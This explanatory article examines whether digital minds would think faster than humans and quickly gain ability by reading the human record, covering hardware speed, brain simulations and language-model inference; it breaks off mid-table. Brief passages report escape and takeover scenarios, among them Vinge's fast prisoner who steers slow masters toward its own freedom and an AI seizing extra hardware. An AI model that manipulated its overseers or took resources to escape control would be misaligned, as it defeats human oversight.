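# The speed advantage of digital minds, and whether reading the human record would make them rapidly more capable

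## What is the argument from speed to rapid learning?

A mind running on a computer might have a speed advantage over a human brain, because electronic parts switch and signal much faster than nerve cells. Several authors argue that a mind thinking thousands or millions of times faster than a person could read most of what humanity has written in a short time and pass on what it learned by copying files. They conclude that it could gain in days or months the kind of ability that takes a person decades of schooling and work. The idea took shape among computer scientists and science fiction writers in the late twentieth century, and it matters to the debate over how much warning people would have before AI systems overtook them.

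### Digital minds and how they learn

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, defines a digital mind as a mind that runs on a computer. Engineers might build one by AI methods, and its psychology could have little or no resemblance to a human's. They might instead scan a particular person's brain and simulate it in enough detail to reproduce its thinking. The result would be a brain emulation, which Sotala calls an "upload". The argument concerns what either kind of mind can do and how soon, and it doesn't depend on whether the mind would be conscious.

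A computer can be fast in two ways. Serial speed is how quickly it completes steps that depend on one another, such as the lines of a proof in which each line uses the one before. Parallel throughput is how much work it does per second when it runs many independent steps at once. Ten translators who each take one chapter of a ten-chapter book can finish it in roughly a tenth of the time one translator would need, but ten mathematicians cannot shorten such a proof by each starting at a different line.

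Sotala relates the two with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a task will split among processors, then *n* processors finish the task faster than one processor by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If nine tenths of a task can be split among processors, a thousand processors speed it up by a factor of about 9.9. A million processors still speed it up by just under 10, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. More processors can also help because people who have them tend to take on bigger problems. Sotala suggests that extra parallel power might work like a larger working memory for a mind, letting it run more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision.

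Much of the evidence about how machines learn from text comes from language models, AI systems that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. Training changes the weights by exposing the network to data, while inference, which means running the finished model, leaves them unchanged. A language model can therefore read a book in two senses. Developers can train it on the book, which permanently changes the model, or a user can supply the book during inference, which lets the model use the text for the current task without storing any of it in its weights.

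### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Electronic components are far faster than neurons.
2. A mind that runs on such components can think far faster than a person.
3. Other digital minds can copy what one digital mind learns.
4. The human record, meaning everything people have written or otherwise stored that a machine could in principle read, is large, and a machine can read it quickly.
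5. Reading the record gives the reader knowledge it can use.
6. Usable knowledge and fast thinking together produce fast gains in ability.

These do not all depend on one another. Fast thinking (2) requires fast components (1), but it also requires that each thought take few enough serial steps not to cancel the hardware's speed advantage. Copying (3) does not depend on speed, since a digital mind that thought at a tenth of the human pace would still be a file its owner could duplicate. It is also easier to accept that a whole mind could be copied than that a single skill could be copied out of it. Sotala observes that duplication requires only enough hardware to run the copies, while transferring separate skills requires people or machines to understand minds well enough to take them apart.

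The premises about reading (4 and 5) could hold even if digital minds never thought faster than people. Suppose a machine takes eight hours to read a book, as a person might, and its owner runs a million copies, each reading different books. Together they would read ten million books in eighty hours. This route relies on copying and parallel throughput rather than faster serial thought, but somebody has to combine what the million readers learned. Neural network training does this by design, since many processors work through different stretches of text and all contribute to changes in one shared set of weights.

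Whether reading yields usable knowledge (5) depends mostly on the learner and on what people have written down. The final premise (6) assumes that ability is limited by knowledge and thinking time rather than by experiments, equipment or other people's cooperation. If the premise about fast thinking is false but the others are true, the result would be a population of very well-read minds working at a human pace. That would still change the world greatly, but in a different way from a single mind rapidly becoming more capable.

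### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is about skill at design and has little to do with speed. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In the passage that Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good does not mention how fast the machine's parts run.

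Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with limited access to data, under masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice, over some years of their own time, that happened to lead to freedom. He called superiority that comes from faster thinking "weak superhumanity".

In 1994, Robin Hanson considered the economic effects of duplicating brain emulations. As Sotala summarises the work, whichever mind would accept the lowest wage could be copied until demand for that kind of worker ran out, so copyable workers might quickly dominate large parts of the economy. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a clearer early statement of how copying would affect learning. Bostrom pointed out that once one AI had mastered a field, later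 AIs could load its program or its weights and perform at the same level immediately, without repeating the training. Whatever one AI learned would therefore add to the stock available to all of them. He also noted that an AI would think twice as fast on hardware twice as fast, even if it learned nothing new.

The most quoted speed figure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky argued that physics permits a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one, without exotic technology such as quantum computing. A human mind at that pace would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds and have more than 19,000 years to think in a week of outside time. Yudkowsky did not offer the figure as a forecast for any machine. Among his reasons to expect sudden jumps in intelligence, he also lists an AI that might "eat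 the Internet", by which he means taking over a huge amount of additional hardware, not learning from the text stored there.

Sotala's 2012 survey makes a more modest claim about speed, which is in some ways more persuasive. A mind only 10% faster than its rivals, with equal skills and resources, would gain more than an extra month every year. He also thought it plausible that digital minds could read faster without losing comprehension.

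Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the fullest version of the argument. The research group AI Impacts reprints the relevant passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The passage begins with hardware, where Bostrom says microprocessors are ten million times faster than neurons. He then writes that a billion copies of an AI program could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. He adds that direct transfer of memories needs a standard format for representing them, which the first brain emulations would not have. He discusses the idea that an AI might read the whole internet in a separate chapter, on how quickly a machine could go from human level to superintelligence.

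Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), their larger thesis is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, allows a thousand transistor operations in a row for the work of one neural spike and still estimates that a mind running on 2025 hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a human. The 2008 figure was a hundred times higher, but it was based on the limits of physics rather than on existing transistors. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they are not predicting what a full simulation of a neuron would require. The supplement also describes minds that copy themselves and "trade experiences".

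### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book divides it into three forms, which are described in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, however fast or slowly it works. Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain cognitive capacity with people who lack it.

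Collective superintelligence is strongest on jobs that split into parts. Speed helps more with a task that doesn't split well, such as the reading-group notes' example of looking up a single fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. The notes suggest that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, because it avoids the overhead of communication. They give a possible exception for groups whose members bring varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind might try the different approaches in turn.

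Bostrom calls the tasks a form of superintelligence can do for itself its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first creating one of the other forms. He holds that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. But this does not address how long the building would take, which is the point in dispute about rapid learning.

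Vinge doubted that speed alone amounted to much. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life. Most speculation about superintelligence seemed to him to assume the merely fast kind, and he expected better guesses to come from thinking about what he called strong superhumanity, which roughly corresponds to Bostrom's quality superintelligence. His example is a fair warning about fast thinking alone, but it applies less to an argument that includes reading, because a fast mind of human quality could understand the books and a dog could not.

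Reading does not belong to any of the three forms. Someone who has read through a library thinks no faster than before and is still one person. Whether they now think *better* or just have more knowledge to draw on depends on how intelligence is defined. Sotala defines it broadly, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so useful knowledge counts directly. Under a narrower definition that separates reasoning ability from acquired knowledge, a machine could absorb the human record and become much more capable without becoming more intelligent.

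### Optimization power and recalcitrance

To reason about how fast a machine might improve, Bostrom uses a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines apply to making the system smarter. (Sotala uses the same phrase for an agent's general ability to achieve its goals.) Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying more effort.

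Suppose a system scores 100 on some scale of ability. Its developers put in 20 units of effort a year, and each point of ability takes 2 units, so the system gains 20/2 = 10 points a year. If the developers double their effort, it gains 20 points a year. If they keep their effort the same but find many easy improvements, so that each point takes only half a unit, it gains 40.

Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own actions are the main cause of its further improvement. The reading-group notes show how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google made internet searches 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast.

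Suppose a system past crossover supplies effort equal to its own ability, starting at 100 units a year, and each further point of ability takes 10 units. The system at first gains 10 points a year. If a point always takes 10 units, growth is exponential and ability doubles about every seven years. If a point always takes 1 unit, ability doubles about every eight months. But if the effort per point starts at 10 units and rises in proportion to ability, the system keeps gaining 10 points a year. Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes as ability grows.

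In the equation, fast thinking raises optimization power, provided the system or others like it are doing the research. If fast minds designed still faster computers for themselves, the result would be what some authors call a speed explosion. Reading lowers recalcitrance, which Bostrom thought might be very low for what he called content, because human civilisation has already produced so much of it and a capable AI could take it in quickly. Participants in the reading group's discussion call such an untapped stock a content overhang. Bostrom thought hardware might be easy to improve too, since a project can buy more of it. He found algorithms hard to assess, though one missing insight might make progress there suddenly easy. He concluded that the transition from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, but he did not exclude decades or longer.

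The reading-group notes object that the equation is true by definition, so it can organise a disagreement about how fast machines will improve but cannot settle one. The equation also lacks a unit, and one participant asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots in the same time is twice as smart, or whether being able to predict the folding of a slightly longer protein makes it smarter by some fixed amount. Reading raises the same difficulty, because there is no known rate for converting the number of books a machine has absorbed into ability.

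## Does faster hardware make a faster mind?

The case for fast digital minds begins with the fact that electronic components can act more than a million times as often as neurons, and signals travel between them more than a million times as fast. Whether a digital mind would be nearly that much faster than a brain depends on how many electronic steps it takes to reproduce one neural step, and on how long the machine's parts have to wait for each other.

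### Parts and signals

In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom says a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. That is a ratio of ten million. He also compares the speed of light with the speed of signals in axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output to other cells. The fastest axons carry signals at about 120 metres per second and light travels at 300 million, so light is about 2.5 million times faster. Signals in ordinary circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which halves that ratio.

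The first ratio depends heavily on what counts as a neuron's speed. Few neurons fire close to 200 times a second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual baseline in the human cortex and hippocampus at 0.5 to 4 firings a second, rising to an average of 10 to 20 or more in some cortical neurons during a task. The microprocessor is a billion times faster than a neuron that fires twice a second.

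But firing rate is a poor guide to serial speed, because a neuron that seldom fires can still respond promptly when it does. The delay between receiving a signal and passing one on matters more. In most connections between neurons, the sending cell releases molecules that cross a narrow gap and change the receiving cell's voltage. The crossing takes roughly half a millisecond to a millisecond, and the receiving cell then adds up many such inputs before it fires. *Scales*, a chapter of Robin Hanson's book on brain emulations, gives at least 20 milliseconds as the usual time for a neuron to react.

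Bostrom illustrates the difference in signal speed by asking how large a brain could be if a signal had to get from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of 0.113 cubic metres, roughly ninety times that of a human brain. Bostrom's figure for an electronic system is about 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres (the AI Impacts copy misprints the exponent), the volume of a dwarf planet about 1,050 kilometres across. A signal must travel at about 0.7 times the speed of light to cross that distance in 5 milliseconds, which is close to the speed of light in optical fibre.

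The example keeps the delay fixed and lets the machine grow. Making the mind faster would require a shorter delay, which limits the machine's size. A human brain is about 17 centimetres long, so its fastest axons can carry a signal from end to end in 1.4 milliseconds. If electronic signals travel at half the speed of light, a machine they must cross 10,000 times as quickly can be at most about 21 metres across. For a million-fold speedup, the limit is 21 centimetres.

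Neurons are slow largely because firing uses a lot of energy. Zanichelli and colleagues roughly estimated how often a fruit fly's neurons could fire. They used the oxygen consumption of a fly's resting brain to calculate how much chemical fuel it has each second, then divided this among its 140,000 or so neurons. That would be enough for about four firings per neuron per second, even if the brain used no fuel for anything else. Thinner axons would use less energy, but Castelvecchi, in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, explains that axons are already nearly as thin as they can be. An axon passes a signal along by opening channels in its membrane that let charged atoms through. These channels also open at random, and in a much thinner axon, one random opening would often start a false signal.

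### The hundred-step limit

Slow neurons limit how many steps a brain can take in sequence in a given time. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people carry out complex behaviour in a few hundred milliseconds, while a neuron needs a few milliseconds for its basic operation. The behaviour must therefore take fewer than about a hundred sequential steps. Bostrom applies the same limit to anything the brain does in under a second, and thinks the true number may be only a few dozen.

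An experiment that Simon Thorpe and colleagues published in *Nature* in 1996 shows how much a brain can do within the limit. They showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained an animal. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, electrodes on the scalp recorded different brain activity depending on whether it contained an animal. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, the brain had distinguished the two kinds of photograph in about fifteen steps. At Hanson's 20 milliseconds, it had done so in seven or eight.

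An ordinary computer program can do very little in a hundred steps. Adding up a hundred numbers one after another takes about that many. The brain can do far more in a hundred steps because some 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses operate at once. If those synapses handle about 100 trillion events a second in total, a single 2 GHz processor that handled one event per cycle would need 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, to get through one second of brain activity.

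The limit therefore gives some support to the idea of fast digital minds, because it means that quick perception and recognition need only a short sequence of steps. Large language models have a comparable depth, since each passes its input through about a hundred layers of calculation to produce one token. But a machine that worked this way would need a vast number of parts acting together at every step, and all of them would have to exchange results before the next step could begin. The limit also leaves open how much happens inside each neural step. If reproducing what a neuron does in 10 milliseconds took twenty million machine cycles in a row, Bostrom's entire hardware advantage would disappear.

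### How many machine steps make one neural step?

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in their 10,000-fold estimate. They start from neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second and transistors that switch a billion times a second, a ratio of ten million. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations in a row for each spike (a single firing of a neuron), which reduces the ratio to 10,000. The allowance limits only the number of operations in sequence, and any number of transistors can take part in each one. In the online illustration for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hundreds of transistors represent the strength of one spike, and they change state 1,000 times as the spike travels along its route.

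A spike involves far more computation in total than 1,000 transistor operations, as some critics object. Even a circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of logic gates, but most of them work in parallel, so they add more to the hardware than to the time. A more serious gap in the estimate, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, is that they count the steps needed to carry the information in a spike but not the steps needed to decide whether the neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors this decision takes, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand flips in series.

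Hanson uses the same method with a faster circuit. He notes that the fastest electronic circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program needed 10,000 of these cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, it would finish in 15 billionths of a second, compared with 20 milliseconds for the neuron. An emulation using that program would run more than a million times faster than a brain. Hanson's estimate is over a hundred times higher than Yudkowsky and Soares's, even though he allows ten times as many steps, because his circuit switches hundreds of times faster than theirs.

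A chip takes many clock cycles to finish a useful piece of work. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) looked at Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made for AI work. GPUs carry out many calculations at once and do most of the computing for modern AI. Fetching data from the A100's nearest shared memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next level 200 to 350. Even a small matrix multiplication, the operation that combines the inputs to one layer of a neural network, takes about 4.5 millionths of a second. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 millionths of a second.

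These times can go into the same calculation, on the assumption that one matrix multiplication does the work of one 10-millisecond neural step:

| Starting point | Neural step | Machine time for the same work | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scales* | 20 ms | 10,000 cycles of 1.5 trillionths of a second | about 1.3 million |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 10 ms | 1,000 operations of a billionth of a second | 10,000 |
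| Small matrix multiplication on an A100 | 10 ms | 4.5 millionths of a second | about 2,200 |
| Efficient matrix multiplication on an A100 | 10 ms | 100 millionths of a second | 100 |

The results differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, mainly because they describe different machines. Hanson imagines the fastest known circuits doing nothing but emulating neurons. Nvidia designed the A100 to complete as many calculations per second as possible, and it does so partly by making each one wait its turn. (This is one reason why language models write at nothing like 10,000 times human speed.)

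An engineer who works on AI chips replied to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that dedicated hardware could avoid most of the waiting. The engineer considered a human reaction that takes 300 milliseconds. Nerves take more than 100 milliseconds of that to carry signals to and from the brain, which leaves time for about 187 neural steps of a millisecond each. A chip running at a little over 6 GHz could react a million times faster if it took ten cycles per step and used optical fibre in place of nerves. But the hardware would be enormous. With a separate multiplier for each weight, a language model of 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100, the A100's successor, has.

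Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit a machine with that much silicon. He estimated that a chip with a million billion multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and that signals could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. At one crossing per step, which Erdil thought was optimistic, the chip would still run 300 times faster than the engineer's millisecond steps, but far less than a million times faster. The engineer proposed dividing the work among some 10,000 smaller chips, with each group handling one layer of the network, so that signals would seldom need to cross the whole machine.

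### Energy, heat and the cost of speed

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in GPU programming, has made the most detailed case that the brain's slowness is good design. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy that physics allows for its computations. A faster brain would therefore need more power, in proportion to its speed. Cannell estimates that an electronic equivalent of the brain, with a circuit for each synapse, would use about 10 watts at a thousand steps a second, 10 kilowatts at a million, and 10 megawatts at a billion. At 10 megawatts, the surface of a brain-sized object would be hotter than the Sun's.

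On a fixed energy budget, a designer has to choose between a small memory that runs fast and a large one that runs slowly. Cannell argues that the large, slow memory is more powerful, because anything that learns has to store at least a record of what it has observed. He concludes that even a superintelligence running on ordinary hardware would have little speed advantage over an artificial brain built from similar parts with the same clock speed.

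Cannell applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Yudkowsky had argued that a skilled builder could make general intelligence with fewer total operations if they could run a billion sequential operations per second, rather than the brain's hundred. Some tasks take far more computation on slow parallel hardware than on a fast serial processor, and he thought the reverse was not true to the same degree. Cannell replies that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it carries out one instruction at a time, because it could do tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of low-precision calculations in the same cycle. The history of AI supports him here, since the most capable systems have been wide, shallow networks running on highly parallel chips.

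However, Cannell's argument is about the most efficient way to build a mind, and an owner who wants speed can pay for it. Ten megawatts is modest for a data centre. Existing chips would need more power than Cannell's ideal machine, and Erdil's figures give a rough idea of how much. He takes the brain's work to be equivalent to about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. An H100 does about as many, but draws 700 watts compared with the brain's 20. At that rate, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would draw 7 megawatts, and one running at a million times human speed would draw 700 megawatts, about as much as a very large data centre. The figure of 10¹⁵ is uncertain, but Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated it for Open Philanthropy in 2020 and consulted more than thirty experts, thought it more likely than not that this much computing power would be enough to match the human brain's abilities.

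Energy therefore makes speed expensive but doesn't set a firm limit on it. Heat and distance together are harder to get around. Hardware that uses megawatts has to be spread out to be cooled, so its signals have to travel farther. The hall 21 metres across would hold a few megawatts of equipment, so a speedup of around 10,000-fold looks physically possible. A million-fold speedup would require a power station's output in a space the size of a human head, unless the design kept nearly all its communication local.

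Memory is a further difficulty. Cannell estimates that a single GPU of 2021 could do as many calculations per second as a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. It would take about a thousand GPUs to hold one brain-sized network, and together they could run a thousand copies of it. Zanichelli and colleagues found a smaller mismatch for the mouse. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one recent GPU can do, and one to two terabytes of memory, but that GPU has only 0.288 terabytes. Whether the thousand GPUs could instead run one mind a thousand times faster depends on how quickly they can exchange results, because a single fast mind needs the chips to communicate at every step, while separate copies need little communication between them.

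Hanson, an economist, argues that because the brain is so parallel, an emulation's owner can make it run faster by spreading its neurons over more processors, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster would cost about a thousand times as much per hour but do a thousand hours' thinking, so each hour of thought would cost about the same. Its owner would have no financial reason to prefer a thousand ordinary emulations. Hanson calls the highest speed at which this holds the "top cheap" speed. Beyond it, each increase in speed makes thought more expensive. He thinks speedups of at least a million times are feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough for the fastest circuits to be worth using, and that the top cheap speed could be lower if they aren't.

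### Brain simulations in practice

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain at any speed. Neuroscientists do run large simulations of nervous tissue, but the largest and most detailed are slower than the tissue itself.

In November 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It covers 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, which helped lead the work (UEC 2025). The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. GeekWire reported that the supercomputer Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called this speed impressive and said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

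Simpler neurons make larger models possible. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. Running on 14,012 GPUs, it took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity when the neurons fired seven times a second on average. A review, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), cites a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, that needs about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate ten seconds of activity. With every core in use, that takes about 16 minutes, which is more than ninety times slower than real time.

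Memory and data movement, rather than arithmetic, hold these models back. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a model that also has 86 billion neurons, puts the bottleneck in the amount of memory and in how fast data can move to and from memory and between processors. It adds that no technology at the time could simulate a nearly whole, realistically structured human brain faster than real time. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues have since simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their measurements show that moving data is hard because the neurons' messages average 357 bytes, while the machine's network links work at close to full capacity only with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages sent one at a time would use about 4% of the capacity, so the software bundles those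 going the same way. When a spike would take several milliseconds to arrive in a real brain, the software can also send it across the network while other calculations continue.

Much smaller models already run faster than real time. In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) describe progress in simulating one that represents the tissue under a square millimetre of cortical surface, with around 100,000 neurons and up to a billion synapses. When researchers published the model in 2014, one second of activity took several minutes to simulate. In 2019 a specialised computer called SpiNNaker ran it in real time, and in 2023 a cluster of 35 programmable chips ran it twenty times faster than real time. Senk and colleagues think a hundred times real time is achievable.

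They also explain that network delays and the time needed to start GPU operations limit the simulation's speed. The model updates its neurons at least once every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. To run a hundred times faster than real time, the machine must complete each update within one microsecond (a millionth of a second). An older network link takes 5 microseconds to deliver a message, and a modern one takes 0.5. On a GPU, one program for simulating the model starts four separate operations at every update, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start. Those starts alone take at least 10 microseconds, which limits the program to about ten times real time however fast the GPU calculates.

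BrainScaleS, built in Heidelberg, avoids these delays with a separate analogue circuit for each neuron. The circuit's voltages follow the same equations as a neuron's, but 10,000 times faster than real time. This happens to equal Yudkowsky and Soares's figure, but so far only a scaled-down version of the square millimetre fits on the machine. BrainScaleS also uses about 12 billionths of a joule for each signal across a synapse, which is tens or hundreds of thousands of times the figure Senk and colleagues give for a brain.

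These simulations are weak evidence about the speed of a digital mind. Most of them leave out learning. Senk and colleagues say that any model needs more computation once it includes long-term changes in the synapses, and that even with the best software, researchers cannot yet study such changes in models larger than the square millimetre. Arkhipov says the mouse cortex simulation lacks learning, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and detailed sensory input, among other things. He told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong. A faithful emulation could therefore be slower than any of these simulations, though Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. A mind built by AI methods would not have to reproduce neurons, just as a calculator multiplies without imitating a person doing long multiplication.

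### Could the timing of a brain survive the speedup?

Some biologists object that a brain has no single control that would make it run faster. Neurons depend on timing. Some respond to small differences in when two signals arrive, and many synapses grow stronger or weaker according to the order in which the cells on either side fire. Axons differ in length, and receptors in how quickly they respond. If an engineer sped up some of these processes and not others, signals that used to coincide would arrive at different times.

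The objection would be strong against speeding up living tissue, but in a simulation all the delays are numbers in the model. The computer calculates the state of every neuron at one moment, then at a moment 0.1 milliseconds later in simulated time, and so on. If it finishes each update sooner, two signals that arrive 3 milliseconds apart still arrive thirty updates apart, and no simulated neuron can detect the change. Programmers have to do extra work to hold a simulation to real time. In practice, researchers have run the same model of the square millimetre of cortex at speeds from twenty times slower than life to twenty times faster, and they check its firing statistics against reference data. In an analogue machine such as BrainScaleS, engineers have to speed up the time constants of the physical circuits together, which is a design problem.

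The objection about the body and the world is stronger. A brain constantly exchanges signals with muscles, glands and sense organs, which would not speed up with it. For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, one second outside would last nearly three hours. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second would deliver a new one about every three minutes of the mind's time, and a person who paused for two seconds before answering a question would keep it waiting for more than five hours. An emulation with no other input would experience something close to sensory deprivation. Its makers could give it a simulated body and room, sped up by the same factor, which would probably need much less computing than the brain. These might keep it sane, but they could teach it nothing about the real world that the programmers had not put in. A computer could, however, supply stored text as fast as the mind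 could read it.

### Ten bits per second

People seem to think slowly even compared with their own neurons. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries information at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They measure the rate by counting how many different things a person could have done in a given time, including only differences that matter to the task.

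Zheng and Meister's main example is a skilled typist who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. For perception without movement, Zheng and Meister use people who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the solver has to take in 65 bits. In one world-record solve the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of just under 12 bits per second. The rate was about 18 for a champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, and 5 for one who memorised binary digits for five minutes. The highest rates in their table are 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

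Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. That is far more than a person's behaviour conveys, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second at about two bits per firing, can transmit about as much information as all of a person's behaviour. Zheng and Meister therefore reject the idea that slow, unreliable neurons explain slow behaviour. A larger part of the explanation is that people can pursue only one line of thought at a time. Someone faced with two tasks at once has to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

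A brain emulation would inherit the brain's restriction to one line of thought, but faster hardware would speed up that line along with everything else. An AI of another design might not have this restriction, in which case it could do more than a person even if its parts were no faster.

The figure of 10 bits per second is also a poor measure of how much thinking a person does. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 possible moves produces five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, and may have thought harder than at any other time that day. Zheng and Meister accept that the rate would be hard to define for some activities, such as dancing or dreaming. The measured values differ by a factor of ten, and each depends on what the experimenter counts as a meaningful difference. A machine can easily exceed 10 bits per second, for example by printing random numbers.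 Comparing its rate with a person's shows which of them thinks faster only if both are doing the same task equally well.

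## How fast do present AI systems think and work?

Language models and people now do many of the same jobs, so their speeds can be compared directly. In late 2026 the most capable models usually write about fifteen times as fast as a person speaks, and the fastest services run such models at a few hundred times the speed of speech. The advantage on whole tasks varies much more, because a task also involves running programs, waiting for websites and correcting mistakes.

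### One token at a time

A language model takes in the text so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to write a reply one token at a time. But it can process the tokens of a prompt together, because they all already exist.

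The chip has to multiply by nearly every weight in the model to produce a token. It can hold only tens of megabytes of data near its arithmetic circuits, so it fetches the weights from separate memory again for each token. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a programmer's account of this limit, explains that the chip does just one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches. Modern chips can calculate far faster than they can fetch, so memory speed limits how fast they produce tokens.

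Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and stores each one in two bytes, which makes 140 gigabytes (GB). The memory of an Nvidia H100 delivers 3,350 GB a second. Reading the weights once takes 140/3,350 of a second, or about 42 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 24 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token comes to 140 billion operations, which the H100 could finish in about 0.14 milliseconds. Its arithmetic circuits therefore stand idle more than 99% of the time. A chip running at two billion cycles a second goes through 84 million cycles while it produces one token, and doubling its clock speed would mostly double the number of idle cycles. (An H100 has only 80 GB of memory, so in practice at least two of them would have to share this model.)

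Long texts slow the model further. It stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and the chip has to read these as well as the weights. For one model with 35 billion weights, the stored results for a text of 200,000 tokens would take up 260 GB, compared with 70 GB for the weights. That model would write the last token at about a fifth of the speed of the first.

Companies use the idle circuits by processing many people's requests together in a batch, so the chip fetches each weight once for all of them. In the example, reading the weights takes 300 times as long as the arithmetic for one request, so the hardware could serve about 300 people at once while each still received 24 tokens a second. Batching raises parallel throughput to about 7,200 tokens a second without increasing the serial speed of any one reply. It helps less with long texts, because each person's stored results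 are different and the chip has to read them separately.

### Adding more chips

A company that wants faster replies can divide the weights among several GPUs, so that each reads only a share. But the GPUs then have to combine their results several times in every layer before any of them can continue. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out how these two effects balance. In a simple version of his model, for short texts and *N* GPUs,

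time per token = weights in bytes / (*N* × memory bandwidth) + layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1).

The first term is the time spent reading weights. The second is the time spent on exchanges between GPUs, with four exchanges per layer, each of which takes longer in a larger group. For the 140 GB model, with 80 layers, the formula gives these speeds:

| GPUs | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
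|---|---|---|---|
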